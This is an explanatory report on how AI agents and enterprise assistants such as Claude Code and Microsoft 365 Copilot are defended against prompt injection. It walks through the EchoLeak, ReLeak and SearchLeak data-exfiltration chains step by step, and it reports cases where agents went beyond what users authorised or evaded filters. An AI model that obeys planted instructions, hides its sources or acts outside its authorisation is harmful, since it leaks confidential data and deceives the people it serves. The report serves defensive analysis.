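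Developers' own accounts are consistent with these experiments. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning people about the danger therefore seems unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

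*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports more selective habits. Of 107 practitioners, 48% said they read permission requests carefully and 21% said they approved by default, but 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the practitioners may be less careful than they reported.

### How auto mode replaces the user

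Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to approve or block actions on the user's behalf. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and other actions that can't change anything run without a check, as do edits inside the project. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about anything the first flagged. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read. Text on an attacker's web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent's explanations can't influence its decision.

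If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster, Claude Code's classifier should block the cancellation, because the user never named that job and it may belong to someone else. Claude then receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for confirmation.

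On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage of auto mode's classifier alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also increased the number of dangerous actions that got through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of these and the full system missed 17%, which is the basis for the claim that auto mode catches about 83%. Because the sample was so small, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

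In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

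The planted-command experiment suggests that few people do. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version made it the default on every plan.

### Auto mode when permission is unclear

Claude Code's auto mode did far worse in outside tests where the limits of the task were ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the forbidden actions and blocked about 20% of the permitted ones. Some of the forbidden actions were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier, but the classifier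 also missed 70% of the forbidden actions it did check.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents' automatic checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively. But for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that forbade the action. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to delete only the user's own.

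The researchers then added the missing rule to each request and had the checkers judge the recorded actions again.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Same actions, rule added | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Same actions, rule added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

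Claude Code's rate for the original requests is higher here than in the first run because its checker is inconsistent. It approved between 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on different occasions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the rules included, none proposed an out-of-scope action, so a clearer request may help more than a better checker.

These tests provide little evidence about attacks. Yang and colleagues included prompt injections, but the agents never proposed an out-of-scope action in response, so the checkers had nothing to catch. Anthropic commissioned a separate test from Trajectory Labs of three Claude models running in auto mode. None of the 720 injection attempts succeeded. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks off, so the test can't show that auto mode added much. The benefit was clearer for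 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where a similar automatic reviewer reduced the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%. Willison said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code users, but wanted more independent confirmation.

### When is it still worth asking?

Yang and colleagues' results give a good reason to ask users for confirmation. Only the user knew the missing rule, so no classifier could find it. If a prompt had shown that the files belonged to a colleague, the user could have answered at once.

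Prompts are also easy to build, and they take little effort to answer if they are rare. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision, a short delay for checking a payment. But coding agents may ask dozens or hundreds of times a day, and one developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Sandboxing makes many of these requests unnecessary.

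People can approve actions they don't understand, which weakens the defence that approval keeps a person responsible for what the agent does. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did something else. Anthropic decided that office workers using Cowork shouldn't have to judge shell commands at all, and its later experiment suggests that professional testers struggle too. Blaming users for approving commands they couldn't evaluate won't prevent the damage, even if it settles who is at fault.

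An attacker may also influence what the agent asks the user to approve. *From Approval to Abuse* (2026) reports that hostile text in a code repository can shape the reusable permissions that Codex and Claude Code request. A reusable permission also covers later actions, so the user may allow much more than the step they were thinking about. Approving each action separately limits this risk but brings back constant interruptions.

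Prompts make most sense for rare actions that the user can understand and can't undo. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Ordinary code should decide when to show a prompt and fill in the real recipient and amount, because a hijacked agent could skip the request or describe the action misleadingly. Chrome uses a fixed trigger for its prompt on sensitive sites, and labels on data could help other products ask only when private or untrusted information is involved. Even a clear prompt about money isn't reliable. About a third of the people who reviewed every action in Yan's study approved a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked the assistant to buy.

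## What did EchoLeak expose in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and how did Microsoft respond?

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office apps, needs the user's approval to send an email. In 2025 researchers showed that it could leak confidential data without the user approving anything. Their attack, EchoLeak, required only that Copilot read an email from a stranger while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the details became public, and nobody has reported a customer losing data. Since then, the company has mostly added detectors and blocked individual routes by which data could leave. Copilot still combines strangers' emails with a company's private files by default. In December 2026 the same research team disclosed three more leaks.

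### How a stranger's email joins private files

A language model has no built-in information about a company's leave policy or sales figures, so Copilot looks up relevant material before it answers. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, and Microsoft calls the lookup step "grounding". When the user types a request, Copilot searches the emails, files, chats and calendar entries the user can access. It adds what it finds to the request, sends both to the model, checks the response and displays it in the app.

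If an employee asks Copilot how to apply for parental leave, it might retrieve the company's policy, a private chat with a manager about dates, and an email that mentions leave. If a stranger wrote that email, its text is then in the same context as the chat and the policy.

Copilot's permission checks don't prevent this, because they depend on who is reading a document and not on who wrote it. They stop employees from using Copilot to open files they couldn't open directly, but employees have permission to read everything in their own inboxes, including emails from strangers. In its security documentation, Microsoft points out that an attacker using prompt injection can reach only what the user can reach. That limit is much less reassuring when the user is a finance director than when the user is a trainee.

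### Discovery and repair

Aim Labs, the research group of the startup Aim Security, found the flaw after spending about three months working out how Copilot operates, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said five months was a very long time for this kind of fix. He said the delay was partly because the problem was so new that it took time to involve the right teams.

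Microsoft finished the fix in May and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim released its research. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install.

The flaw's official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two severity scores out of 10, a critical 9.3 from Microsoft and a high 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's score is higher partly because the company counted effects beyond Copilot, which seems right for an assistant that can read so much of an organization's data.

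Microsoft told Fortune that the flaw had not affected any customers. Aim knew of no victims either, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Microsoft didn't explain in its statement how it had checked, but there is no evidence that any customers were affected.

EchoLeak was demonstrated on a real product, and no data theft is known to have followed. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks that had already worked against a dozen products. Many of those attacks required the user to click a link before any data leaked.

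*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own account, calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack still depended on the employee asking Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives onboarding and leave of absence as examples of suitable topics. The researchers made retrieval more likely by making one email relevant to many common workplace questions.

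The attack could steal anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had retrieved. This data could be very sensitive, but it was less than the user's whole mailbox.

### The protections that failed

A classifier was supposed to catch the injection before it reached the model. The researchers wrote the email as if its instructions were meant for the employee and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through. Ravia considers such emails inherently hard to detect.

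To get the stolen data out, the researchers had Copilot write it into a link to the attacker's site and include the link in its answer. Copilot had a filter to remove links to outside sites, but the filter didn't recognise every valid way to write a link. At this point, the attack still depended on the employee clicking the link.

With an image, the user didn't have to click, because a browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page. Copilot's filter was supposed to remove external images too, but it had the same gap.

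The last barrier was the page's content security policy, which limits the domains from which the browser may load images. The policy didn't allow the attacker's server, but it did allow many Microsoft services, some of which would fetch content from another address. The researchers first found such a service in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that didn't require this. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams passed the stolen data to the attacker's server. Claude Cowork similarly leaked data through an approved domain.

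Copilot normally shows which documents it used, but the email contained an instruction not to mention the email. The employee would probably have seen nothing more unusual than a broken image.

The classifier was the only probabilistic control. The link filter and the domain list were ordinary code, and they failed because their rules had gaps. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, calls this a complete failure of Copilot's isolation mechanisms. But these mechanisms screened what entered and left the model, and none separated the stranger's email from the private documents once both were in the context.

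### Would Microsoft's layers have stopped it?

In July 2025 Microsoft (2025) published an account of its defences against indirect prompt injection. The post doesn't mention EchoLeak, but it says that Microsoft doesn't rely on blocking every injection and instead designs its systems so that a successful one causes no harm. It describes five main layers:

- **Marking untrusted text.** Spotlighting, which Chrome also uses in some form, puts random markers around outside text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it. The system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way.
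- **Detection.** A classifier called Prompt Shields looks for injections and can alert a company's security team.
- **Blocking known exits.** After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that route in code. It took similar steps against other exits, including certain untrusted links.
- **Consent.** Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it.
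- **Governance.** Companies can use permissions and sensitivity labels to limit which data Copilot uses.

Asking users for consent couldn't stop EchoLeak, because Copilot only displayed an answer and never took an action that required approval. The consent requirement probably did make the attack harder, since without it the researchers could have simply made Copilot email the data. Governance could have reduced the data available to steal, but Ravia says that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

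Marking the email might have made the model less likely to obey it. Nobody has published a test of this on EchoLeak, and in Google DeepMind's tests, attackers who adapted to a similar defence usually beat it. Detection had already failed once, and although a classifier retrained on the EchoLeak email would probably catch close copies, an attacker could reword the message.

The remaining defence, blocking the routes by which data could leave, would certainly have stopped the attack if the rules had been complete. Either a filter that recognised every form of image and link or a domain list that excluded any service able to forward a request would have been enough. Reddy and Gujral reach a similar conclusion in a table that matches defences to the stages of the attack. They expect strict image rules to stop the zero-click theft, but they don't expect marking untrusted text to stop it on its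 own. Their table is theoretical, since they worked from public information and ran no experiments.

They are less consistent about restricting Copilot to internal sources by default. In their table, the final leak would still succeed, but in the text they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. The second claim is more convincing, because Copilot can't follow instructions in an email it doesn't retrieve.

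### Closing exits one by one

Gruss told Goldman that the underlying problem needed either "ad hoc controls" or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. Microsoft has mostly chosen ad hoc controls. Reddy and Gujral mention that it began removing from outside content the kinds of links and images used in EchoLeak. This addresses the attack but leaves the email in the same context as the private files.

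Microsoft's definition of a vulnerability may encourage this approach. The company treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as data theft, so a team can close a report by blocking the route through which data would leave. This is a sensible priority, since blocking that route inconveniences users very little.

The weakness is that data can leave a product like Copilot in many ways, and new features add more. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another data leak, in Copilot's Enterprise Search. Its report *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that could steal emails, meeting details and private files. The instructions arrived through a link the user had to click, so it didn't depend on Copilot retrieving a stranger's email. But according to The Next Web, the data left through a Bing service that fetched outside addresses, much as the Teams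 service had done in EchoLeak.

The closer comparison is ReLeak, which the former Aim team, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed on 3 December 2026. Each of its three zero-click attacks begins with an unopened email that Copilot retrieves when the user asks for something. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists three ways for data to leave: an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. It adds that a documented sandbox block on outbound traffic failed. Microsoft patched the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks.

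The image exit is the most telling of the three. In July 2025 Microsoft said that it responds to a reported flaw by looking for variants and protecting against the whole class, but more than a year later an image address could still carry data out of Copilot. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but ReLeak is good evidence for it.

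Microsoft could block more of the routes through which data can leak at once with a broader rule. For example, Chrome's limit on model-generated web addresses would probably have stopped EchoLeak if Copilot had applied it to every address in its answers. Microsoft would still need to separately limit network access for code that Copilot runs.

### Keeping outside email away from Copilot

One newer control does change what enters the context. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced a setting that stops Copilot from finding, summarizing or using emails from outside the organisation. The setting checks the sender's domain in ordinary code, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If it works as described, it would have stopped EchoLeak at the first step, and probably all three ReLeak attacks.

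Few companies are likely to have this protection. The setting is off by default and has been in public preview since June 2026. In November, Microsoft postponed general availability from early 2027 to June 2027.

Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the setting with a message from Google about payments. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The block also applies to old emails, so Copilot can answer the same question differently once the setting is on. The setting treats emails from a company's sister organisations as external if they use separate Microsoft 365 accounts, even when the company has formally linked them.

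The setting would make Copilot much less useful to a salesperson who wants a summary of a customer's complaints. Office 365 IT Pros suggests applying it only to people whom attackers are likely to target, such as executives. The setting also applies only to email, so a stranger's text could still arrive in a shared document. If a colleague forwards a stranger's email, the forwarded copy would presumably count as internal.

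Microsoft has been quicker to add detection. Since July 2026, Defender for Office 365, its email security service, has scanned messages for prompt injections before delivery and handled them like phishing. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that this is on by default for customers with the more expensive Plan 2. The scanning gives Microsoft another chance to catch an attack, but an email written like ordinary business correspondence, as EchoLeak's was, might get past this classifier too.

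Information-flow control could avoid the choice between reading all outside email and reading none, so Copilot could still summarize the customer's complaints. In a July 2025 post, Microsoft described FIDES as research and said that "deterministic architectural changes" were still to come. Microsoft has since added FIDES to its developer tools, but a December 2025 version of its documentation on Copilot's defences against injection lists classifiers, human approval and the removal of unnecessary ways for data to leave, but no information-flow labels. To stop EchoLeak, information-flow control would also have to treat loading an image as sending data, because Copilot never called a tool to send anything.

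## What do inherited permissions, sensitivity labels and data-loss prevention stop in enterprise assistants?

Enterprise AI assistants mostly reuse the rules companies already had about who may read which files. Inherited permissions stop employees from using an assistant to open files they couldn't open themselves. Sensitivity labels and data-loss prevention can keep particular files out of the assistant's answers. Nearly all of these controls depend on how secret the data is, not on whether an outsider wrote it. They can therefore limit what an attacker steals through prompt injection, but they rarely stop the injection itself.

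### The assistant can read whatever its user can read

According to Microsoft, Copilot runs every prompt with the permissions of the person who submitted it. If a trainee without access to the payroll folder asks what the directors earn, Copilot can't retrieve the payroll file, however the trainee words the question. This permission inheritance is deterministic and on by default.

A prompt injection acts with the permissions of the user whose assistant reads it, as EchoLeak showed, so instructions in a stranger's email could make the finance director's Copilot access the payroll folder.

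Inherited permissions also work only if they are set correctly, and in many companies they aren't. Companies open sites to all their staff, create public links and leave old group memberships unchecked, so employees can often read files that nobody meant them to see. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and tells her that her job ends in February.

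Brenda is fictional, but Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, told John that it had seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who shouldn't have had it. Zenity sells protection against this problem, and Bargury gave no numbers. Still, the explanation is convincing. Companies relied on the effort of searching to deter curious employees, and an agent keeps searching after dead ends. Microsoft itself lists oversharing among the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

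Oversharing also makes prompt injection more dangerous. An attacker who hijacks an employee's assistant can look for any file the employee has permission to open, including files the employee doesn't know exist.

### What a sensitivity label does

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that a company attaches to a file or email. Companies manage these labels in Purview, Microsoft's suite of data-protection tools. A label alone doesn't keep a file out of Copilot's answers. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) advises administrators to check which usage rights the label grants and whether a data-loss prevention rule applies to Copilot before promising their lawyers that the label keeps files out.

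Sensitivity labels that encrypt a file also set usage rights, so a company can let someone view the file without letting them copy text from it. Copilot will then link to the file but won't summarize it. Microsoft lists Copilot in the Edge browser as an exception. It can use encrypted text from the open tab even when the user has no right to copy it, unless the company also runs data-loss prevention in Edge.

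Data-loss prevention (DLP) is software that looks for sensitive data and blocks it from going where company policy forbids. An administrator can write a rule that lists certain labels, and Copilot then leaves the content of files and emails with those labels out of its answers. This control became generally available in June 2025, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025). It is optional, and a company has to create a rule to use it.

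*DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) shows that when a rule blocks something, Copilot tells the user it left out some relevant content because of company policy. The blocked file can still appear in the answer's citations, so a user who can't get a summary of a restructuring plan might still learn from the file's title that a restructuring is planned.

The rules don't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. At first they covered only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services, but Microsoft extended them to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any location from April 2026 (*DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, 2026). A label on a team or site doesn't apply to the messages and pages inside it, and Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams chats.

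A label rule can't protect a sensitive file that nobody has labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control for Microsoft's Copilot Cowork (not Anthropic's Claude Cowork) that would exclude unlabelled files and emails if Purview has already classified their contents as sensitive. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027.

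### Do Copilot's answers take the strictest label?

Sensitivity labels mostly carry over to what Copilot produces. Copilot Chat displays the highest-priority label among the items it used. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates also take the highest-priority label in their source data. In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026) asked for a Word report based on a "Highly Confidential" conversation, and the finished report already had that label. If Copilot can't apply an inherited label, for example because the destination file is read-only, it doesn't add the text. But users can replace the label afterwards, and can remove it if their company doesn't require one.

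Labels spread in a similar way in FIDES, but Purview combines them more crudely. Purview keeps only the label with the highest priority number, while FIDES works out who may read all of the sources. Suppose a report draws on one file that only HR staff may open and another that only lawyers may open. If the HR label ranks higher, the report takes that label, and its encryption would let HR staff open the report even if they had no right to read the legal file. Under FIDES, only someone in both groups could read the report.

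### What does Copilot scan prompts for?

Purview can also check the prompts employees type. An administrator chooses "sensitive information types", such as credit card numbers, passport numbers, or terms the company defines. In Microsoft's example, a company planning a secret merger adds the project's code name, and Copilot refuses any prompt that contains it. A milder rule lets Copilot answer from internal data but stops it from searching the web.

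The data-loss prevention scan of prompts covers only typed text, so an employee can still upload a file full of card numbers. Microsoft supplies a default policy for this scan, but says it starts in simulation mode, which only logs what it finds.

Prompt scanning helps when users carelessly type sensitive data into a prompt, but it does little against injection. In an injection attack, the user's question is usually innocent, and the sensitive data is in a file that Copilot retrieves. As Microsoft describes the web-search rule, it wouldn't detect a secret from one of those files if an injection made Copilot include it in a search.

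### The labelling fault of early 2026

In early 2026 a bug made Copilot Chat summarize emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders even when the emails had a confidential label and a DLP policy should have excluded them. Microsoft blamed "a code issue" in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Microsoft reportedly learned of the fault in January, and by 10 February it was rolling out a fix.

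Microsoft said the Copilot error gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, according to UNB's *Microsoft admits Copilot error exposed some confidential emails*. That is plausible because the permission check is separate from the DLP rule, and the affected emails were in the users' own folders. The notice also appeared on a support site for National Health Service staff in England. According to Ada Derana, the NHS told the BBC that the contents of any emails Copilot processed would stay with the people who wrote them, and that no patient information had been exposed.

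The direct harm was probably small, but the fault was hard for customers to detect. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), from Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, reports that the site's own organisation was affected and didn't notice until a reader left a comment, even though its writers specialise in these products. While the fault lasted, a successful prompt injection could have reached labelled drafts that a customer believed Copilot couldn't use. Nobody appears to have reported such an attack.

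### Controls on Chrome's agent and in Teams

Google instead applies DLP in the browser. Chrome Enterprise Premium, a paid version of Chrome for companies, checks the agent's data transfers against the same rules as the employee's, so the agent can't export records that the employee may not export. Berschadski says Chrome can block an attempt to send personal or financial data to a public chatbot, for example. Chrome also logs the agent's work and marks in the browser's history which pages the agent opened in the background. Both should help a company investigate an incident.

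Checking data on its way out is often more useful than excluding it from the start, because the agent can still read a customer's record and use it on a permitted site. It is also closer to what FIDES does. But Berschadski doesn't describe any record of who wrote the content that led to an action. One suggested use is collecting and reconciling invoices from suppliers' websites. An attacker could plant text in an invoice that makes the agent enter the wrong bank details. No confidential data would leave the company, so a rule against leaks wouldn't block this. The User Alignment Critic or the employee would have to catch the change.

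Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions inside a Teams channel, has weaker protection than Copilot. It checks the permissions of the person who asks, but everyone in the channel can read the answer. If a manager asks about a salary file, the agent could summarize it for colleagues who have no right to open it. Microsoft warns users of this risk when they ask a question and lets administrators turn the agent off. DLP rules can't stop Channel Agent from summarizing labelled files, and another channel's agent can reuse its answers. FIDES's rule on permitted readers would block the salary summary, because some members of the channel aren't allowed to read the file.

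### A confidential file and a hostile email

Suppose Ben, a finance manager, asks Copilot to list the open questions about a planned reorganisation. Copilot finds the plan, which is labelled "Highly Confidential" and which Ben is allowed to read. It also finds a stranger's email about reorganisations, which contains hidden instructions to send the plan's contents to an outside address.

| Control | Does the model receive the plan? | Does the model receive the email? | Likely result |
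|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited permissions only | Yes | Yes | The injection can try to leak the plan |
| Label shown on the answer | Yes | Yes | Ben sees a warning label, but the leak is still possible |
| DLP rule for that label | No | Yes | The plan is safe, but Copilot can't use it to help Ben |
| Block on external email | Yes | No | Ben gets an answer, and the injection never reaches the model |
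| Information-flow control | Yes | Yes, possibly only in a quarantined model | Ben gets an answer, and code blocks the transfer |

When the DLP rule works, it protects the plan completely. The injection could still leak anything unlabelled that Copilot retrieved, such as a Teams chat about the plan, or add false information to Ben's answer. The rule also applies when there is no hostile email, so Copilot can never help Ben with the document he most needs to understand.

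Of the Microsoft controls in the table, only the block on external email depends on who wrote the content. Unlike information-flow control, it can't let Ben use a supplier's email while preventing that email from influencing where the plan goes.

Purview mostly acts when Copilot retrieves an item or labels the result, while FIDES checks every tool call. Checking at retrieval is reasonable for an assistant that only answers questions. But an agent may read a file, query a database, write a message and send it, all within one request, and a label on the finished answer can't protect data the agent has already sent.

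### What Agent 365 and separate identities add

If an agent uses an employee's permissions, a company can't easily give it less access than the employee has. The company can do so by giving the agent its own identity. Microsoft's Agent 365 manages both agents with their own identities and those that use an employee's. It keeps a register of a company's agents, records their activity and lets administrators restrict them. It costs $15 per user per month, or comes with the Microsoft 365 E7 subscription.

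An agent that sorts support tickets could have its own identity with access only to the ticket queue. Instructions hidden in a customer's ticket could then make the agent misuse the queue, but it couldn't reach the payroll folder. This follows the NCSC's advice to limit the privileges of a model that processes text from strangers. The separate identity also lets a company see which actions the agent took and suspend the agent without locking out an employee.

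Much of this is new, and several parts are still in preview.

| Feature | Release status |
|---|---|
| Managing agents that act with a user's access | Generally available since May 2026 |
| Managing background agents with their own access | Generally available since May 2026 |
| Managing agents with their own access in team workflows | Public preview in May 2026 |
| Microsoft identities for agents from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Preview in November 2026 |
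| A continuously updated risk rating for each agent | Preview in November 2026 |
| Temporary privileges that an agent holds only for a task | Preview in November 2026 |

Agent 365 also lets administrators restrict agents' connections to approved websites. This control covers agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, and agents on employees' computers. Microsoft lists it as generally available. Companies can also apply data-loss prevention (DLP) rules to Agent 365 agents, according to Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations*.

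Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents by November 2026. This figure reflects how quickly companies are adding agents, but not how many of them have narrow permissions. In the same month, Microsoft (2026) warned that agents inherit "unnecessary privileges, persistent access, and weak governance", and said that a company's backlog of badly managed accounts would become a security problem for its agents.

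Separate identities help least when the job needs broad access. An agent that organises an employee's inbox has to read the inbox, whichever identity it uses. If the ticket-sorting agent also has to look up customers' accounts, an attacker can use a ticket to try to make it reveal another customer's account.

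## Which products have shipped quarantine or information-flow control?

Since May 2026 Microsoft has offered developers an experimental feature that uses code to check who may read each piece of data before an agent sends it anywhere. With such checks, an agent that sorts support tickets could look up customers' accounts much more safely. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has a finished product called Agentic Workflows that hides most strangers' text from its agents by default when they work on public code repositories. Both are for software developers, and consumer assistants seem to have adopted only parts of these designs.

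### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, now includes FIDES, the label-tracking design from Microsoft's researchers. Developers have to turn FIDES on and then do further work to use it.

They label the data each tool returns. Integrity is marked as trusted or untrusted, as in the research version, and confidentiality as public, private, or a stricter level for personal data. These confidentiality levels are cruder than the paper's sets of permitted readers, because a "private" label can't specify that Ben may read a file but Dan may not.

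Developers also set limits on tools that take actions. A developer might bar the file-writing tool from running once the agent has read anything untrusted, and the comment tool once it has read anything private. Before each call, FIDES checks these limits against the run's combined label. If the call would break a limit, FIDES blocks it or, if the developer prefers, sends it to a person for approval.

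FIDES also hides untrusted text behind variables and has a quarantined model read it. This is Willison's Dual LLM pattern, which developers now get by default. The pattern adds the cost of a second model, and the agent has to work from summaries.

### From a hostile issue to a blocked comment

Microsoft's example is an agent that triages GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests people post there. It can read issues, post comments, and read and write files. An attacker posts a believable bug report that ends with an instruction to read a file of secrets and publish its contents as a reply. Microsoft turns off hiding for this example, so the main model reads the whole report.

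1. The agent reads the issue, which has the labels untrusted and public.
2. The model falls for the instruction and opens the secrets file. FIDES allows this, because opening the file doesn't publish anything. The file is private, so the run is now both untrusted and private.
3. The model tries to post the secrets. The comment tool accepts only public data, so FIDES stops the call before it runs, or asks the user to approve it.

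If the attacker had instead asked the agent to overwrite a configuration file, the limit on the file-writing tool would have blocked the write. Even though the model does everything the attacker wants in this example, the secrets stay private unless the user approves the comment.

Microsoft gives two different explanations for why the comment fails. In the introduction, it fails because the agent has read untrusted text, but in the walk-through, it fails because the agent has read private data. The difference matters to anyone copying the design. If only private data blocks a comment, a hijacked agent that has opened no private file can still post whatever the attacker dictates, such as a false claim that the maintainers have confirmed a bug. If untrusted text also blocks a comment, the agent needs approval to reply to any stranger's issue, and those replies are a large part of its job.

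The sample also restricts legitimate work. Microsoft gave the agent a file-reading tool so that it could quote source code in replies, but the sample labels every file private, so a reply that quotes harmless code would also need approval. Developers could fix this by labelling public files as public. Typo fixes are harder to allow, because the rule forbids untrusted text from leading to a file change, and a stranger's typo report is untrusted text.

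### The limits of the first release

Microsoft lists several limitations of FIDES and asks developers for feedback on them. The most serious is that FIDES treats any unlabelled tool as a source of trusted, public data. If a developer adds a tool that fetches web pages and forgets to label it, the agent can act on a stranger's page as though the developer had written it. The developer might not notice, because nothing would look broken. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which seems much safer because a forgotten label would then block actions and somebody would investigate.

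As in the original design, one untrusted item marks the rest of the run as untrusted. An agent that works through fifty issues would lose its file-writing tool after the first, unless the developer hid the text or removed it from the conversation. Microsoft has suggested relaxing the labels when the agent summarizes its history. That could be risky because a summary of an attacker's text may still contain the attacker's instructions.

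Approval requests show the user the tool and the label that caused the block, but not the full reasoning behind the block. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that many users would approve such a request anyway. The quarantined model also answers only one question at a time, so it can't work through a long document over several turns.

Microsoft advises developers to skip FIDES if their agent has no powerful tools, because the worst outcome is then a wrong answer. That is sensible for many agents, but less so for one that reports how much to pay on an invoice, because a wrong answer could lead someone to pay the wrong amount.

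### Labels in Copilot CLI and GitHub's MCP server

In June 2026 Microsoft described prototypes that bring the same labels to two GitHub products. One is Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. If the user turns on a feature flag, Copilot CLI keeps a single label for the whole conversation, updates it after every tool result, and checks it before certain actions. So far the checks cover only some of the tools in GitHub's own MCP server, which connects agents to GitHub, and none in other MCP servers.

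The other product is that MCP server, which labels its results if the user adds a line to its configuration. It labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. These rules don't depend on the content of the text, and they are roughly right. But an employee might paste a customer's bug report into a private repository, and the server would then label the customer's words as trusted.

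The labels address an attack that researchers demonstrated around mid-2025, in which an issue in a public repository made a coding agent publish data from a private one. If an agent has read from both repositories, its conversation is now labeled untrusted and private, and the policy stops the agent from posting in public.

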